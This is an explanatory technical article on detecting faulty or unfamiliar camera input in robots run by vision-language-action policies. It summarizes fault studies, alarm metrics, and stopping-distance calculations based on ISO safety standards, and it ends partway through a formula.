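# Detecting bad or unfamiliar camera input so that a robot can stop safely

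## What a camera monitor does and the terms needed to judge it

A camera monitor is software or hardware that checks, while a robot runs, whether the images guiding it are still fit to act on. If they are not, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot slows down, stops or passes control to a person (a handover). Robots need this check because many now run on a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into motion commands. The network keeps producing commands even when a camera goes dark or a working camera shows a scene nothing like the training data.

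Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a cup, with one camera viewing the whole table and another on its wrist. Halfway through the reach, someone's hand covers the wrist camera. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists a worker's hand over the lens, a nearby object and a lighting outage among the ordinary causes of a black view. The arm's next movement depends on how the robot turns camera images into motor commands.

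### From the lens to the motors

The policy's input, called an observation, consists of the latest image from each camera, the instruction, and proprioception, which is the robot's own measurements of its joint positions and gripper state. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical design, with two or three images per robot and a list of joint angles. An encoder converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image inside the network, and the rest of the network receives the embedding instead of the image.

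The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands produced together. For π0, the chunk holds 50 commands, but the robot carries out only some of them before the policy takes new images. Black and colleagues executed 16 commands on arms that run at 20 commands per second and 25 on robots that run at 50 per second, so the slower arms moved for 0.8 seconds between image updates and the faster robots for 0.5 seconds. Computing a chunk took 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

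These figures vary with the installation. *Rho* (2026), which presents a more recent VLA policy, treats the number of executed commands as a deployment choice, and the humanoid policy in *ω-0* (2026) predicts 25 commands but executes 8. Some robots stand still while the policy computes. Others continue executing the old chunk while the network prepares the new one, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls asynchronous inference. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes this process step by step.

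If a hand covers one camera's lens just after the policy has taken its images, an arm that receives 20 commands per second keeps moving for up to 0.8 seconds on commands computed from a clear view. The policy then computes the next chunk of commands from one clear image, one black image and the joint angles.

A monitor can take readings at several points along this path. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing monitors into input-level (the images), feature-level (the policy's internal activations, including its embeddings) and output-level (the predicted actions). For cameras, it makes sense to add frame timing. The monitor in *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares images, timestamps, proprioception and recent actions, because a nearly static image can mean a legitimate pause or a stale feed. Joint readings can reveal a stale feed by showing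 that the arm is moving while the image stays still.

Where a monitor takes its reading also limits how early it can raise an alarm. An image check can run on every frame the camera delivers. Embeddings and actions are available only when the policy runs, which on the slower arm above is once every 0.8 seconds unless the builder adds extra passes through the network. But these readings take little extra time to score. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed 0.026 milliseconds to score activations that the policy had already computed, compared with about 550 milliseconds for an external model with four billion parameters that processed the video.

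### Why a black image still produces motion

In π0, each chunk begins as random numbers. The network then corrects it ten times by the rule

A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

where A is the chunk, o the observation and v the correction that the network computes from both. A black image changes o, and so it changes v. The loop still runs ten times and still ends with 50 commands. No step tests whether o makes sense, and no output value stands for "cannot tell".

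Suh and colleagues tested two VLA policies, π0.5 (the successor to π0) and Nvidia's GR00T, in simulation with the wrist camera black from the start. Task success fell from 95.3 to 21.3 percent for π0.5 and from 99.3 to 8.0 percent for GR00T. The average size of a movement command fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.67 for π0.5 and from 0.80 to 0.53 for GR00T, in the policies' own units. Both policies failed most of the time but still commanded movements that averaged about two thirds of their usual size or more.

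One could try to train the policy to stop by pairing black images with commands to stand still. Suh and colleagues instead used blackout training to help the robot finish its task despite the blackout. This raised success in some conditions and increased unintended contact or disturbance of nearby objects in others. A policy that works through a blackout is more capable, but something else still has to decide when the robot should not be working. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, argues more generally for mechanisms that operate around a learned policy, on the grounds that no amount of training data covers everything a deployed robot will meet.

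### A bad image, an unfamiliar scene and a coming failure

Three questions about the arm and the cup are easy to confuse: whether the image is bad, whether the scene is unfamiliar, and whether the task will fail. The answer to any one of them can be yes while the answers to the other two are no.

- **Only the image is bad.** Suh and colleagues blacked out the scene camera of a real WidowX arm whose job was to put a block in a bowl. The block, bowl and table were the usual ones, and the arm succeeded in nine of ten trials.
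- **Only the scene is unfamiliar.** Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, changed block sizes, target positions and the starting pose of a chair, among other things, with the cameras working normally. They kept a separate category for changed rollouts that nevertheless succeeded. (A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, from start to success or failure.)
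- **Only the task fails.** Bhardwaj and colleagues had an arm pour coffee beans into a bowl. Beans can spill by chance while the policy's actions look entirely normal, and the spill takes up a small part of a sharp, familiar picture.

The usual technical term, out-of-distribution (OOD) input, means input unlike the policy's training data, whether or not the image is sharp. For a policy that never saw a blackout in training, a black frame is OOD even though the scene in front of the robot is familiar. An OOD score can therefore rise both for a hand on the lens and for a new tablecloth, which call for quite different responses.

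OOD also has no clear border. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs in steps, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9. At some point the photographs stop being normal input, but nothing in the data marks where. The paper argues more broadly that unfamiliar input is the wrong target for a monitor because it leads to both kinds of error. A monitor that rejects everything unfamiliar raises false alarms on inputs the network would have handled, and it lets through familiar-looking inputs that the network gets wrong.

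Robot experiments support this. One detector that Römer and colleagues tested measures how far an embedding lies from clusters of embeddings from successful runs. It would have needlessly interrupted 76 percent of the successful runs. *SAFE* (2025), which trains a detector on both successful and failed runs, calls the assumption that any unseen scenario is a failure "overly restrictive" for general-purpose policies. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite case, in which a policy generates inconsistent actions and fails without any visual anomaly.

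Much work still treats unfamiliarity as the thing to detect, mostly because failed runs are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) frames failure detection as OOD detection over time so that successful runs are enough for training. A robot's outputs are also harder to check than an image classifier's. A robot can reach for a cup in several equally good ways, so there is no single correct command to compare each output with, and the true label is usually available only when the rollout ends.

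Aviation researchers have distinguished these checks more carefully. For a system that finds the runway in a landing camera's image, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three jobs: checking that operating conditions are within the specified limits (which can include an image's brightness and contrast), checking that the input resembles the training data, and checking for signs that the model is about to be wrong. This is close to the division above, although a frozen frame can pass any brightness test. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a failure that pixel checks and output checks both miss. An image can look valid and yield a confident answer while the internal features that the answer should rest on are missing.

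What a monitor should detect depends on what its alarm is for. *EqC* (2026) holds that a person should step in only when the policy is failing its task, and labels every successful rollout as needing no intervention. That rule suits a monitor meant to save an operator's time, but it suits safety less well. In two of the nine successful blackout trials on the WidowX, the arm touched something it should not have, yet the *EqC* rule would count an alarm in either trial as a mistake.

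### Counting alarms

A monitor produces a score, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. To judge it, run it on rollouts whose outcome is known and count. Suppose there are 100 rollouts, 20 of them hazardous, with these invented results:

| | Hazardous (20) | Safe (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 8 |
| No alarm | 4 | 72 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of hazardous rollouts that set off an alarm, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of safe rollouts that set off an alarm, 8 of 80, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, 16 of 24, or 67 percent. Precision depends on how common hazards are, and a working robot should meet them in far fewer than one in five rollouts. Accuracy is the least useful figure because a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 80 percent on this table.

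All of these numbers depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more hazards but also interrupts more safe work. ROC-AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, summarizes performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly picked hazardous rollout scores higher than a randomly picked safe one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It is a fair way to compare scores, but a robot uses only one threshold at a time, and ROC-AUC can vary widely in small tests. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' study, which had 20 rollouts per task, the monitor got 0.26 on the bean-pouring task, worse than guessing, when its training data included that task, and 0.84 when they held the task out.

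The table also doesn't show when each alarm came. If 6 of the 16 correct alarms came after the gripper had already struck something, they were too late to prevent the collision and count as misses for the purpose of stopping safely. Recall then drops from 80 to 50 percent, and the monitor produces 10 useful stops instead of 16, with the same 8 false alarms.

Published evaluations often use more generous scoring. Agia scores a warning at any moment of a failed rollout as a true positive and reports the detection time separately. Römer and colleagues point out that a detector that waits until the last step to decide will probably look accurate but be useless, so their timestep-wise accuracy gives a correct alarm less credit the later it comes. Seligmann and colleagues average detection time over all failed rollouts and use the full episode length as the detection time for a missed failure,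 so that a detector can't look fast by catching only the easy cases.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show how much this matters by comparing two versions of the *SAFE* detector in simulation, one that scores each moment with a simple network and one that carries a memory of earlier moments. The two versions have almost the same ROC-AUC over whole episodes, 0.930 and 0.923. With the threshold set to allow 5 percent false positives, the simple version had caught 8 percent of failures halfway through the episode and 77 percent by the end, while the version with memory had caught 37 percent halfway through and 72 percent by the end.

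Agia distinguishes erratic behavior, such as conflicting commands that drive the arm into its surroundings, from a robot that has merely stopped making progress. Of the two, only erratic behavior needs a fast alarm. A lens covered while the arm is reaching needs one too. For these urgent failures, a detection time given as a fraction of the episode is too coarse, because whether the arm could still have stopped depends on its speed and braking distance.

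## Listing the camera faults and what a robot does under each

How urgent an alarm is depends on the fault as well as on the robot. A hand can cover a lens between one frame and the next, while grease takes weeks to build up. The arm's behavior differs too: a policy that does little damage with a black wrist camera can shove objects around the table when the same camera freezes. A designer should plan for at least these faults:

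| Fault | Usual cause | How it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Lighting outage, nightfall, wrong exposure setting | In one frame, or over an hour |
| Overexposure | Sun or a lamp shining into the lens | Within a few frames, often as the arm turns |
| Motion blur | Fast movement during a long exposure | With each fast movement; it ends when the arm slows |
| Defocus | Knocked lens, object too close | At once, or as the arm approaches |
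| Partial or full obstruction | A hand, a tool, the object in the gripper | Within a few frames |
| Dirt or water on the lens | Dust, grease, splashes, condensation | Dirt over days or weeks, a splash at once |
| Noise | High amplification in dim light, electrical interference | As the light fades, or at once |
| Dropped or delayed frames | Busy network or overloaded computer | At once, often on and off |
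| Frozen frames | Sensor or communication failure | At once, with no visible change in the image |
| Moved camera | A knock, a remount, a loose bracket | At once, or by slow drift |
| Unfamiliar but clear scene | New objects, surfaces or layout | Whenever someone changes the workplace |

In practice, several of these faults occur together. Motion blur grows with the camera's speed and exposure time, and *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) uses these two quantities to set the strength of its simulated blur. A wrist camera moving sideways at 0.5 meters per second with a 20-millisecond exposure smears each point across 1 centimeter of the scene, which is a lot when the gripper has to close on a cup handle. In dim light, an automatic camera exposes for longer and amplifies the signal more, so a darkening room can add both blur and noise to the image.

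Hefny and colleagues tested visual SLAM, software that works out a moving camera's position from its images, and found that night and fog together degraded its performance much more than either alone. They also found that a gradually worsening fault can cause a sudden failure. In one test with both night and fog, a 3-meter change in visibility raised the position error about 93-fold.

### Black and frozen cameras

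Most studies of camera faults record only whether the robot finished its task. Suh and colleagues also recorded what the arm touched, how hard it pressed and how fast its joints moved. They ran two policies, π0.5 and GR00T, on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks for a Franka Panda arm, and disturbed either the scene camera or the wrist camera. A blackout replaced the image with black pixels. A freeze kept supplying the image from the moment the fault began while the simulation continued. The fault began either with the first image of the episode or up to half a second after the gripper closed. Each condition had 150 episodes (ten tasks with 15 starting positions each), and they trained separate versions of each policy with and without proprioception.

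These are the results for π0.5 with proprioception and a fault from the start, as percentages of episodes:

| Camera and fault | Task success | Other objects disturbed | Sustained high force | A joint over its speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scene, black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Scene, frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| Wrist, black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
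| Wrist, frozen | 0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

"Disturbed" means that an object other than the target moved more than 2 centimeters and stayed there for at least six steps. "Sustained high force" means more than 100 newtons for five steps in a row (a quarter of a second).

Success rates are poor with either a black or a frozen wrist camera, but the arm moves much less safely with the frozen one. With the wrist camera frozen, the arm was touching something it shouldn't in 19.5 percent of steps, compared with 1.4 percent with the camera black and 2.0 percent with no fault. The pattern was similar with GR00T, where a joint exceeded its speed limit in 82.0 percent of episodes with the wrist camera frozen and 3.3 percent with it black.

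The 36 percent force figure includes the arm pressing against itself, and the simulation log doesn't record which two surfaces met, so the figure is not the rate at which the robot would strike a person or an object. Failed episodes also run longer than successful ones, which leaves more time for something to go wrong, but this can't explain much of the gap between black and frozen wrist cameras, since π0.5 failed nearly four times in five with the black one.

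π0.5's average command was about the same size with the wrist camera frozen as with it black. The harm from a frozen image more likely comes from where the commands send the arm, which changes over time.

Suh and colleagues compared the direction of each movement command with the direction in a matching run without a fault. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions agree, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. With the wrist camera frozen from the start, the median similarity was 0.99 to 1.00 for the first 20 steps (one second). In steps 50 to 79, roughly 2.5 to 4 seconds in, it was −0.10 for π0.5 and 0.07 for GR00T, meaning the commands' directions were essentially unrelated to those in the fault-free run.

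This makes sense because a frozen image is correct at first and becomes wrong only as the arm moves. The policy may keep commanding an approach that the arm has already made because the wrist view still shows the object at its original distance. Stopping the arm in the first second would avoid most of the harm, but a monitor that looks for strange commands would find nothing strange that early. When the wrist camera froze after the gripper had closed, π0.5 had more joint-speed violations than in a blackout, but the extra ones all came after the first 50 steps.

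Blackouts can affect the robot sooner. The effect was clearest in GR00T without proprioception, whose median similarity under a wrist blackout was only 0.50 in the first second. With proprioception, both policies stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 for that second under either blackout, so the arm at first moved in nearly the right direction. But the policies switched the gripper between opening and closing more often under blackout, and without proprioception a black wrist camera often made the gripper close from the beginning.

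The timing of the fault also changes which camera matters. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 still succeeded in 77.3 percent of episodes with black frames and 69.3 percent with frozen ones. When the scene camera froze at the same point, it succeeded in only 6.7 percent. This may be partly because π0.5 relies more on the scene camera while carrying something. When the researchers gave it images from different moments for the two cameras, its commands followed the scene camera in 61.5 percent of tests during transport and 23.0 percent early in the episode. GR00T followed the wrist camera more often in every phase.

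Once the robot is holding something, a black wrist camera may be more dangerous than a frozen one, because the arm can drop the object. Without proprioception, π0.5 dropped its object in 28.7 percent of episodes after a wrist blackout and 6.7 percent after a wrist freeze. GR00T did so in 42.7 and 6.7 percent. With proprioception, the difference nearly disappeared. In 150 episodes, π0.5 dropped its object six times after a blackout and three times after a freeze, and GR00T did so ten and six times. These are too few drops to establish which fault is worse when the robot has proprioception.

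### What proprioception can and cannot replace

Joint readings (proprioception) show where the arm is but not where the cup is, and the results mostly reflect this. With the wrist camera black from the start, only the versions with proprioception ever succeeded. With the scene camera black, proprioception raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points for π0.5 and 12.0 for GR00T. It also improved control of the arm. In wrist-blackout episodes, GR00T exceeded a joint speed limit 3.3 percent of the time with proprioception and 18.0 percent without it.

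Adding correct joint readings (proprioception) did little to offset the false image from a frozen wrist camera. Success stayed near zero with or without proprioception, and π0.5 disturbed other objects slightly more often with it (42.7 percent of episodes) than without it (37.3 percent).

To find out which parts of the image mattered, Suh and colleagues hid selected things from one camera while leaving them physically in place. When the arm's links and the gripper's palm were hidden from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded 18.7 percent of the time without proprioception and 63.3 percent with it. When the objects were hidden from the wrist camera, it succeeded only 2.7 percent of the time with or without proprioception, even though the scene camera still showed them.

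A sharp wrist image with the objects missing was therefore worse for the task than a black one. Over the first 105 steps, about five seconds, π0.5 with proprioception also disturbed other objects in 20 percent of episodes when the objects were missing from the wrist view and 23 percent when the view was frozen, compared with 2 percent when it was black. These numbers come from separate experiments on one policy, but they suggest that a believable image with the wrong content is more dangerous than no image.

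### Blur, light, obstruction and moved cameras

The evidence on the other faults is broader but less detailed. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces 10,030 altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. Its "sensor noise" category is misleadingly named, since it consists of motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog and a view through textured glass.

OpenVLA-OFT, an open policy that succeeds in 97 percent of ordinary LIBERO episodes, scored 89 percent under altered light, 76 percent under blur and fog, and 56 percent with the scene camera moved. A version trained without a wrist camera scored 77, 50 and 10 percent under the same conditions. Much of the policy's tolerance to these faults evidently comes from the wrist camera, and a blackout test supports this. Three policies still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent of episodes with the scene camera black and the wrist camera working,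 but success was close to zero with both cameras black.

Training can remove much of the weakness. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 further runs with altered scenes and images, and its score with a moved camera rose from 56 to 93 percent. The test used the same kinds of alteration at different settings, so the gain may not carry over to faults that were not in the training data.

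Newer policies have improved unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent success across all the LIBERO-Plus alterations, 2.1 points above π0.5. FlowMem, the method in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), reaches 88 percent under blur and fog and 88 percent with a moved camera after training only on ordinary LIBERO data. But the policy in *PLaW-VLA* (2026) scores 93 percent under altered light, 55 percent under blur and fog, and 42 percent with a moved camera. In *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), success falls from 90.5 percent on the easiest alterations to 56.3 percent on the hardest.

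A single policy can fail much more sharply than these averages suggest. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies at three strengths of each fault. π0.5 kept 67 percent of its normal success rate under the weakest motion blur, 36 percent under the middle level and 0.5 percent under the strongest. Another policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68 percent at all three levels, so a designer can't assume that a blur limit that is safe for one robot is safe for another.

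Partial obstruction was more consistently harmful. Of the 22 changes that Chen and colleagues tried, including changes to instructions and motor commands, it reduced success the most on average. The seven policies kept about a third of their normal success, and the best of them kept only 44 percent.

Moving a camera slightly has little effect on a robot's success rate, but moving it further can reduce it sharply. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to the robot's hardware at five levels of severity. At the first level, average success across all the changes fell only from 93 to 91 percent. At the third level, remounting the scene camera in a new position cut average success to 45 percent. Twisting and shifting the wrist-camera bracket was the most harmful change for π0.5.

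Cui and colleagues also simulated a calibration error between camera and arm, which rotates every movement the arm makes. Averaged over the five steps, the error reduced π0.5 from 97 to 75 percent. No check on a single image could reveal this error, because it doesn't change the image.

All these tests set the fault before the robot starts, or leave it in place for the whole episode. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, introduced changes partway through the task instead, and compared each run with another that had exactly the same actions up to that point. Their results for π0.5, in percentage points of success, were:

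- a moved target object: a loss of 34.6
- a shifted scene camera: a loss of 23.9
- image noise with part of the view blocked: a loss of 22.3
- five irrelevant objects added to the table: a loss of 10.9
- new colors throughout the image: a loss of 2.0
- changed lighting: a gain of 0.2, effectively no change

Unfamiliar scenes belong on a list of camera faults because the largest loss came with a clear image. The faults don't rank in the same order for every policy, and the policy DiT4DiT lost 67.9 points to noise and 24.4 to new colors.

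A fault that starts later tends to lower the success rate less, because the arm has already covered some of the distance. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 51.3 percent of episodes when the camera had moved before the start and 55.3 percent when it moved while the arm was approaching the object. For the policy X-VLA, the figures were 1.3 and 12.4 percent.

### Late frames in a robot that plans ahead

Some robots choose movements with a world model, a network that predicts the result of each candidate series of actions. A planner then picks the series whose predicted result is closest to the goal. In *Beyond Task Success*, Lee and Zhang (2026) tested one such planner with ten kinds of degraded input on 50 simulated tasks that involved moving a drawer.

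The planner succeeded in 60 percent of tasks with clean images, 52 percent with either dark images or motion blur, 50 percent with overexposure, and 66 percent with a delay of either five or ten steps. With only 50 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for every difference from clean images included zero, so the results are too uncertain to rank the faults by outcome or to show that delay helps.

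The planner's ranking of possible actions is more informative. Lee and Zhang took the series of actions that the planner ranked first out of 300 with clean images and checked its rank with degraded ones. Its median rank stayed first in darkness but fell to 32nd with a five-step delay and to about 90th with a ten-step delay.

They also altered the planner's history of three images and found that its ranking depended on whether the newest image was up to date. Replacing the newest image with the one before it moved the best series to 19th place. Replacing the middle image with an older one left that series in first place, although the two substitutions changed the network's internal representation by almost the same amount.

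Delay disrupted the planner's choices without lowering its success. Lee and Zhang suggest that different movements can reach the same goal and that frequent replanning may correct early mistakes. This could also explain why delay seems mild here while freezing severely harmed the performance of π0.5 and GR00T, since errors eventually become visible in delayed images but not in a frozen one. However, the robots, tasks and control methods all differ. In a second test, with another world model and a cube to move, only 2 of the 5 episodes in which delayed images reached the planner ended in success. That model did worse in darkness, succeeding in 2 of 15 episodes.

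### Where the real arm behaved differently

Suh and colleagues also tested the other camera faults on the real WidowX arm that put a block in a bowl in nine of ten trials with its scene camera black. They used only π0.5 on this arm, with faults present from the start and ten trials per condition. With proprioception, the arm succeeded in all ten trials with no fault, in five with the scene camera frozen, and in none with either wrist-camera fault.

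The wrist-camera results are consistent with the simulation. Zero successes in ten trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28 percent, a range that includes the simulated 21.3 percent for a black wrist camera. The scene-camera results disagree with the simulation. Nine successes in ten trials implies a true rate of at least about 60 percent, compared with 23.3 percent in simulation, and five in ten is far above the simulated 2.7 percent for a frozen scene camera.

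The most likely explanation is that the real policy had learned only one task, from 100 demonstrations with a single block and a single bowl, so it may have needed the wider view less. It still needed its joint readings, because the version without them failed every trial with either scene-camera fault.

The simulated and real results also differ on extreme joint positions. In simulation, freezing drove the arm toward the ends of its joint range much more often than blackout did, but the real trials didn't consistently show this. Precautions in the real trials may have hidden the effect, since the controller shortened oversized steps and kept every joint at least one degree inside its limits, and the operator ended some failed trials early. The operator noted unwanted contact and drops but didn't measure force, so the real trials couldn't check the most alarming simulated result, which was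 sustained force in more than a third of frozen-camera episodes.

### Ranking the faults by harm

Physical harm was measured only for black and frozen cameras and in the hidden-object test. The other faults are ranked by how much they reduce task success, which is a poor guide to harm, so their order is provisional.

1. A camera that freezes before the robot has grasped anything. Success is close to zero in simulation, the arm pushes other objects around in about 40 percent of episodes, and the image gives no outward sign of trouble.
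2. A sharp image that misplaces or omits the objects, as when a camera moves a long way or the target shifts. The hidden-object test suggests real danger, but nobody in these studies measured contact after a camera had moved.
3. A black or fully covered camera. With the wrist camera black the robot usually fails without hitting much, while a black scene camera led to more disturbed objects in simulation and yet mostly to success on the real arm. If the robot is holding something and has no proprioception, a wrist blackout belongs at the top of the list.
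4. Partial obstruction, strong blur, heavy noise and a dirty or wet lens. These can ruin a task completely, but the point at which they do so varies a great deal between policies.
5. Short delays and occasional dropped frames. This low place depends on small experiments with planners, and a long delay would behave more like a freeze.
6. Changed lighting or background in an otherwise clear image. Most recent policies with a wrist camera lose little.

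## Working out how fast the monitor must react

An alarm comes early enough if the robot can still stop before it hits anything. This depends on how fast the robot is moving, how long the brakes take to come on and how hard the robot brakes. Before choosing a detector, a designer can calculate how early the alarm must come and rule out detectors that are too slow.

### Adding up the delays

Suppose a gripper is moving at 0.5 meters per second when a hand covers its camera. The camera takes 30 frames per second, and the monitor checks every one. The delays here are an invented example that later sections reuse:

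| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next frame | 33 ms |
| Transferring and scoring that frame | 30 ms |
| Waiting for two more bad frames to confirm the fault | 67 ms |
| Sending the stop command to the drives | 20 ms |
| Total before braking starts | 150 ms |

The first row assumes the worst case, in which the hand arrives just after the camera has taken a picture. The confirming frames guard against false alarms from a single odd image, and they take more than twice as long as transfer and scoring. A faster camera would therefore help more than faster scoring software. Halving the 30 milliseconds for transfer and scoring saves 15 milliseconds, while a camera with 60 frames per second saves 50, because it shortens both the wait for the next picture and the wait for the confirming frames.

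The monitor also has to score frames as fast as the camera delivers them. Otherwise it has to skip frames, and the first wait grows to the length of a whole scoring run. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, found a similar delay in a system that slows a robot arm when a camera shows a person nearby. They had the robot's controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera and timed how long the robot took to slow down. Delays were longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice.

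A test like this is worth copying for a camera monitor because it includes delays that nobody thought to list. But Bricher and Müller ran theirs for 300 seconds per detection method, and delays longer than any they measured may be possible. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety practice for robots with learned control, gives a similar warning about latency statistics. If 99 percent of responses meet a deadline, the robot still needs something that stops it safely in the other 1 percent.

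### From delay to stopping distance

During the delay t, the gripper keeps its speed v and covers a distance v × t. It then brakes with a constant deceleration a and takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The stopping distance d is the sum:

d = v t + v²/(2a)

At 0.5 meters per second, a gripper that brakes at 2.5 meters per second squared travels 0.075 meters before braking and 0.05 meters while braking, or 0.125 meters in all. At 1.5 meters per second, those distances are 0.225 and 0.45 meters, or 0.675 meters in all. Tripling the speed makes the stopping distance more than five times as long, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

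The speed also determines which improvement helps most. At 0.5 meters per second, the delay accounts for 60 percent of the stopping distance, so a quicker alarm helps a lot. At 1.5 meters per second, it accounts for only a third, and better brakes or a lower speed would help more. The delay and the braking contribute equally at 0.75 meters per second.

Now suppose the robot acts on an alarm only when it reaches the end of an action chunk, and each chunk lasts 0.5 seconds. If an alarm comes just after one chunk ends, the robot doesn't act on it until the end of the next. The delay grows to 0.65 seconds, and the stopping distance at 0.5 meters per second triples to 0.375 meters, even though the monitor scores each image as quickly as before.

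Checking only between chunks can still be useful. If the monitor checks each image before the policy uses it, the arm never carries out a chunk computed from a rejected image. That may be enough in a workspace where nothing else moves. The longer distance matters when something has moved into the arm's path since the last image, and a policy with half-second chunks would react slowly to that even with a perfect camera.

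The formula also assumes that the gripper isn't speeding up when the fault begins. If it accelerates at 2.5 meters per second squared throughout the 150 milliseconds, it reaches 0.875 meters per second and needs 0.256 meters to stop, about twice the original figure. It is safer to use the highest speed the arm could reach before the brakes come on.

### The highest speed for a given clearance

Often the designer knows the clearance, c, and needs the speed. Setting d equal to c and solving for v gives:

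v_max = √(a²t² + 2ac) − at

With 0.30 meters of clear space ahead, the gripper in the example can move at up to 0.91 meters per second if the robot acts on alarms immediately, but only 0.41 if it acts on them between chunks. With 0.10 meters, the limits are 0.43 and 0.15. Waiting until the end of a chunk therefore reduces the speed limit by a larger proportion close to objects, where a robot arm does most of its work.

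The clearance has to come from the last good image, because a black frame gives no distances and a frozen one gives old distances that look current. Counting from that image also simplifies the timing. In the example, braking starts 150 milliseconds after the image was taken, no matter when the hand arrived between two frames.

Unlike a table or a wall, a person may have moved since the last good image. Suppose that image showed someone 1 meter from the gripper, walking toward it at 1.6 meters per second. If the gripper is moving at 0.5 meters per second, the robot takes 0.15 seconds to react and 0.2 seconds to brake. The person covers 0.56 meters in those 0.35 seconds, which leaves 0.44 meters, more than the 0.125 meters the gripper travels before it stops. If the gripper is moving at 1.5 meters per second, the robot takes 0.75 seconds to stop. The person could cover 1.2 meters in that time,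 so they would collide with the arm while it was still moving.

Adding the person's speed, v_h, to the calculation gives a lower speed limit:

v_max = √(v_h² + a²t² + 2ac) − at − v_h

If the person is 1 meter away in the last good image, the speed limit is 0.80 meters per second. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) similarly limits an arm's speed based on its current distance to a person. If the robot acts on alarms only between chunks, no speed is low enough, because the person can walk 1.04 meters in the 0.65 seconds before braking begins.

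The movements of both the person and the robot matter until the robot has stopped. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) predicts the smallest distance between them during that time by comparing the distance now, at the end of the reaction time and at standstill. A camera monitor needs the same prediction, but it has to start from the last good image and should assume that someone is standing just outside the picture.

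### The distance rules for machines and industrial robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes two standards that apply this reasoning to people near machines. In ISO 13855, ISO (2024) sets rules for placing safeguards such as light curtains, laser scanners and pressure-sensitive mats. The safeguard has to be far enough from the danger that the machine becomes safe before anyone reaches it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the 2024 formula as:

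S = K · T + D_DS + Z

- **S** is the separation distance, the minimum distance between the point where the safeguard triggers and the hazard. It can't be less than 100 millimeters.
- **K** is the approach speed: 1,600 millimeters per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching hand or arm. If the higher speed gives more than 500 millimeters, the designer may use the lower one, but S must then be at least 500.
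- **T** is the overall system response time. It includes the response of the safety controls, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. Engineers who measure it must use the highest of ten results.
- **D_DS** is how far a hand or other part of the body can get past the safeguard before triggering it.
- **Z** allows for effects such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes.

If the hazard itself moves and the person could approach from any direction, the standard adds a further distance, S_M. For a machine that isn't accelerating, this is:

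S_M = v₀ T − ½ a t_m²

Here v₀ is the machine's starting speed, a is its deceleration, and t_m is its braking time. In the gripper example, T is 0.35 seconds and t_m is 0.2 seconds, so S_M is 0.175 − 0.05, or 0.125 meters, the same stopping distance as before. Adding the 0.56 meters the person travels gives 0.685 meters, before any allowance for reach or uncertainty.

ISO assumes that nobody runs, jumps or falls toward the machine, and that everyone is at least 14 years old. Those assumptions suit a factory better than a home. ISO also measures a machine's stopping distance from the moment the safety function starts, so that distance leaves out the time a camera monitor needs to notice the fault, which is most of the 150 milliseconds in the example.

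The second standard, ISO 10218-2, covers installed industrial robots. ISO (2025) includes a method called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. The required distance is in a binding annex. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the editions and found that the 2025 one had taken over most of an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which was only advisory. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* quotes that specification's formula:

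S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

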